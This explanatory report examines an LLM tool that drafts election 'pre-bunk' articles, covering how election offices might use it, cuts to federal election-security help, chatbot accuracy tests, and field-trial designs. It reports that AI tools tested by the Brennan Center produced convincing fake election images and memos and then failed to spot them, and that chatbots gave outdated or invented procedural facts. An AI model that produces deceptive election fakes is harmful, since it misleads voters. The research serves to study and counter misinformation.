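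A short dose gives people less to copy, but the model exceeded the length limit in the blue-shift article. The most useful safeguard would be to add the missing label inside the dose itself, telling readers that the example is made up.

A safer pre-bunk would put the claim and the correction in the same sentence, such as "You may see posts about a 3 a.m. 'vote dump', which can happen when a large county reports its mail ballots all at once." Anyone who copied this would spread the explanation too. But readers would no longer see what a manipulative story looks like, and seeing one may be part of how inoculation works. The team could compare the two versions in an experiment, and until then an election office should probably use the safer one.

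The tool gives people who want to spread rumors little new, since they can already write a fake news story themselves or ask another LLM for one. The added risk comes mainly from the publisher's name, because a fake story about a vote dump is much more convincing in a screenshot from an official election website than in an anonymous post.

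## Could election officials use it in a real campaign?

An election office could use the tool today, but it would speed up only one of the four steps needed to protect voters from a new rumor. Someone has to spot the rumor early, verify the facts, write and approve a text, and get it to voters before the rumor reaches them.

| Step | What the tool does | What the office still has to do |
|---|---|---|
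| Spot the rumor | Nothing | Watch social media, calls and emails, and compare notes with other offices |
| Verify the facts | Nothing | Check records and talk to the people involved |
| Write and approve the text | Drafts an article almost instantly | Check every name and number, and decide whether to publish |
| Reach voters | Nothing | Mail it, advertise it or persuade local media to run it |

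Suppose a ballot scanner breaks down at 9 a.m. on election day, and half an hour later a popular post claims it was rejecting one party's votes. The office first has to find out what happened, which might take two hours. If an employee needed another hour to write the article, the tool would cut the response time from three hours to two. By then many voters would have seen the post, so the article would debunk the rumor after it had spread.

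Officials can avoid some of this delay by preparing for predictable problems. CISA's old "Rumor vs. Reality" page already had an answer for broken scanners: the paper ballot is the official record, so poll workers store it securely until officials can count it. An office could turn that into a pre-bunk in July and check it without time pressure. The LLM would then help mostly with volume, such as writing versions for different counties and voting methods.

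### The team's plans and the midterms

Sinclair told Caltech that election officials are answering "phone call after phone call, email after email" about rumors, and that tools like this one will make their jobs easier. Linegar said the team is working with state officials on chatbots that answer questions using each state's laws and procedures. The announcement doesn't name the states.

None of the team's announcements mentions an election office that used the tool in the November 2026 midterms. Caltech and WashU published theirs before the election, so they could only have reported plans or early trials. After the election, Alvarez discussed rumors on the Haynes Foundation podcast with Kathay Feng, a senior deputy at the Los Angeles County registrar's office. According to the foundation's description of the episode, they talked about how AI can help counter misinformation, but the description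 doesn't mention the county using the tool.

The team is also exploring social media posts and short videos. These would be easier to distribute than a full article, but a post has little room for a forewarning, a weakened dose and a refutation. If a post can't fit all three, it should at least keep the facts. Sherlock, Hopkins and Moore tested short posts on 1,252 people in *Who are Effective and Trustworthy Messengers for Election-Related Communications?* General pre-bunking posts, such as a reminder that angry words spread further, slightly lowered ratings of false election headlines. Posts with digital literacy tips had no detectable effect on ratings of false headlines but lowered ratings of true ones. A short version of a Caltech pre-bunk that kept only the closing advice might do the same.

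### What happened to federal help

CISA's rumor page went offline sometime between 7 January 2025, when the copy that Linegar and colleagues cite was archived, and June 2025, when they revised their preprint. The reason is unclear, but the timing fits a wider retreat by the agency.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended CISA's work helping election officials monitor social media for false claims. In February, the agency's acting director ordered a review of every position and program connected with election security, including work on misinformation, according to CBS News. An email to state officials in March said CISA was taking "appropriate actions" against employees who had helped states monitor false claims, according to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025).

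The conflict goes back to 2020, when CISA used an earlier version of the page, called Rumor Control, to debunk false claims that Trump was promoting. Michigan Public (2025) reports that he dismissed the agency's director partly because of this. A CISA spokesperson, giving the current administration's view in Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026), said that under Joe Biden the agency had exceeded its legal authority and engaged in "electioneering and censorship".

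That charge combines two different activities, CISA's monitoring and its rumor page. The monitoring sometimes led to requests that technology companies remove posts, which is open to reasonable debate. The agency had already stepped back from this practice, especially after a critical congressional report in 2023. The rumor page only published facts, so the case against monitoring barely applies to it.

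States also lost much of their early warning. The administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and stopped funding the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which alerted states to threats seen elsewhere. Connecticut's secretary of state, Stephanie Thomas, says in *State officials say the Trump administration has been absent on election security* that federal briefings used to let her office run public information campaigns against disinformation it knew was coming. Now, she says, "We have no briefings." Officials can't pre-bunk a rumor without this kind of notice, even if they can write the pre-bunk faster.

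CISA published a 13-page election security plan on 24 September 2026, forty days before the midterms. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026), the plan mentions no specific threats for 2026 from Russia, Iran or China. State officials disagree about how much help they have lost. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said that some assistance had continued throughout, including free security reviews of public websites. Several other secretaries of state said that services they used to get were unavailable. Website reviews are useful, but they don't help an office predict which rumors will spread.

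In 2024 CISA ran an election-day war room, updated reporters every few hours and taught the public about foreign disinformation. The New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent from the action" on election day in 2026, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The EI-ISAC still operates as a membership organization and planned to restart its own situation room with private vendors. Members must pay fees, though its chair hoped to make arrangements for small offices that can't afford them.

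Election officials might not resume the partnership even if the money were restored. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that many election officials would now turn down federal help because they no longer trust the government. He also says that the administration itself spreads false information about elections. This is a new problem for a tool that depends on official facts, because a county that publishes a pre-bunk about non-citizen voting may now contradict the Department of Homeland Security. Voters who trust the president will then have an official source for rejecting the pre-bunk.

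### Where the facts could come from now

An office could still use most of the archived CISA page's explanations of audits, signature checks and voter-list maintenance. But nobody is updating the page, and it referred readers with local questions to their state and local officials and to the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors.

State offices are the best replacement because they know their own laws and have the records. CISA's *Rumor Control Page Start-Up Guide* (2023) is for state and local governments that want to build their own page modeled on the federal one. A state could maintain one fact sheet for all its counties, and each county could add local details. This would save small offices most of the research.

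Someone has to keep the fact sheet current. For elections from 2024 to 2026, Arizona law gives voters five calendar days after election day to fix a signature that officials can't verify, instead of the five business days that used to apply in federal elections. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots about this in June 2026, five gave the old deadline. A pre-bunk based on an outdated fact sheet could contain the same error under the county's name, and a voter who believed it might lose their vote.

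### Do public chatbots already do the job?

Ordinary chatbots already reject election rumors most of the time. ISD asked chatbots from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary ones about voting, and five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

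| Type of answer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Ordinary question: outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |
| Leading question: rejected the claim | 91% | 89% |
| Leading question: endorsed the claim | 1% | 2% |

The chatbots were better at rejecting conspiracy theories than at explaining how to vote, so the state chatbots that Linegar's team is developing could be more useful for questions about deadlines and identification than for rumors. Quality also varied a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark.

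ISD calls its results on false claims a best case. It asked each question once, with no follow-up, and most of the claims were well known. Real users may argue with a chatbot until it gives in. The Brennan Center tested that possibility between February and August 2026. Its researchers wrote false claims based on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results, then put them to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims even when pressed, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

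The chatbots still made factual errors while rejecting the claims. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The Caltech pre-bunks contain similar mistakes.

People can also use the same companies' products to create the rumors. Every AI tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots then failed to recognize the fakes, even their own. A pre-bunk can make such a picture less convincing by explaining beforehand how officials guard drop boxes and check ballots, but it doesn't show whether a particular picture is real.

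### What a dedicated tool would add

A pre-bunk's main advantage is that it can reach people who never ask about a rumor. ISD cites surveys in which about 10% of Americans said they get news from chatbots, while 60% said they read AI summaries of search results. Those summaries may be less reliable than chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with the ratings company NewsGuard in which search summaries disputed false stories from foreign governments less often than chatbots did, though still in most cases.

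An election office can check the text before voters see it, which it can't do with a chatbot's answers. This matters most for Spanish speakers, who got the worst answers in ISD's test. But the Caltech team hasn't reported testing its template in Spanish, so an office would need a fluent speaker to check the translation and the facts.

New local rumors are hardest for both. ISD warns that chatbots may do worse on claims that journalists and fact-checkers haven't covered. The Caltech tool has the same weakness until somebody enters the facts. Once an office has them, it could simply publish them on its website, where chatbots that search the web can find them. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations in answers to ISD's ordinary questions. For the leading questions, the chatbots relied more on news media, so the office should also send its explanation to local reporters.

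It is also unclear whether an office needs the Caltech template. An employee could give any good LLM a fact sheet and ask for a short article explaining why a rumor is false. The team never tested its template against this simple request, and the results of Carey and colleagues suggest that a plain explanation might work just as well. An inexpensive direct comparison would help offices decide whether to adopt the template or just write a better fact sheet.

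### Which messengers voters believe

An election office has to choose whose name to put on its messages. The studies described earlier suggest that state election officials and Republicans who defended the 2020 result are both good options for reaching Republicans. Neither study compared identical messages under different names, so part of the effect may have come from the content.

Sherlock and colleagues designed a more direct test. They paired the best messages from their first study with 12 messengers, including an ordinary citizen, a celebrity, a pastor, a fact-checker, a local nonprofit, and several versions of election officials and their offices' pages. The 2022 election ended the study before they had recruited as many people as planned. They had 618 participants, or about 50 per messenger, which was too few to identify the best messenger unless the differences were large.

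An office could run a larger version of this test with its own pre-bunk. One group of voters would get it from the county, another from a local Republican official, and a third from officials of both parties. Until there are results, having officials of both parties sign the message is a sensible default in a county where members of both parties oversee elections. It adds no expense and makes the message harder to dismiss as one party's propaganda.

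### Getting voters to read it

Unlike the survey's participants, a voter who gets a pre-bunk in the mail can throw it away. Suppose a county sends a pre-bunk to 100,000 voters and 10,000 read it. If the August results applied to those readers, about 550 fewer of them would believe the rumor right after reading, and about 110 fewer at the follow-up. Even these estimates are generous, because they assume all the readers then see a persuasive article promoting the rumor.

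Postage for a mailing like this would cost far more than paying an expert to write one article. The savings from the LLM would matter more online, where an office could publish dozens of pre-bunks at little extra cost. But the people who visit an election website and read about voter rolls may already be the most willing to trust it.

There is some evidence that pre-bunking can work outside surveys. In a field test for the 2022 study of technique videos that Gizmodo covered, researchers ran the videos as YouTube ads and gave viewers a one-question quiz within a day. Viewers were about 5% better at recognizing the technique than people who hadn't seen the ads. This is encouraging because YouTube users had not come to take part in a study. But the quiz measured whether people could recognize manipulation, not whether they believed a rumor, and reading an article takes more effort than watching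 an ad that plays by itself.

No comparable field trial has tested the Caltech articles. A county could run one by mailing a pre-bunk to a random half of its voters and then surveying both halves, but the trial would need to be large. If one recipient in five read the article and believed the rumor half a point less, the average effect across all recipients would be only about 0.1 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 35,000 survey responses, more than most counties could get.

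Counting calls and emails would be more practical. A large county could send the pre-bunk to randomly chosen precincts and record how many questions about the rumor come from each precinct over the following weeks. Fewer calls wouldn't prove that people believed the rumor less, since some might have stopped asking because they no longer trusted the office. But the count would show whether the tool reduces the workload Sinclair described, and a lighter workload may be reason enough for a busy office to use it.
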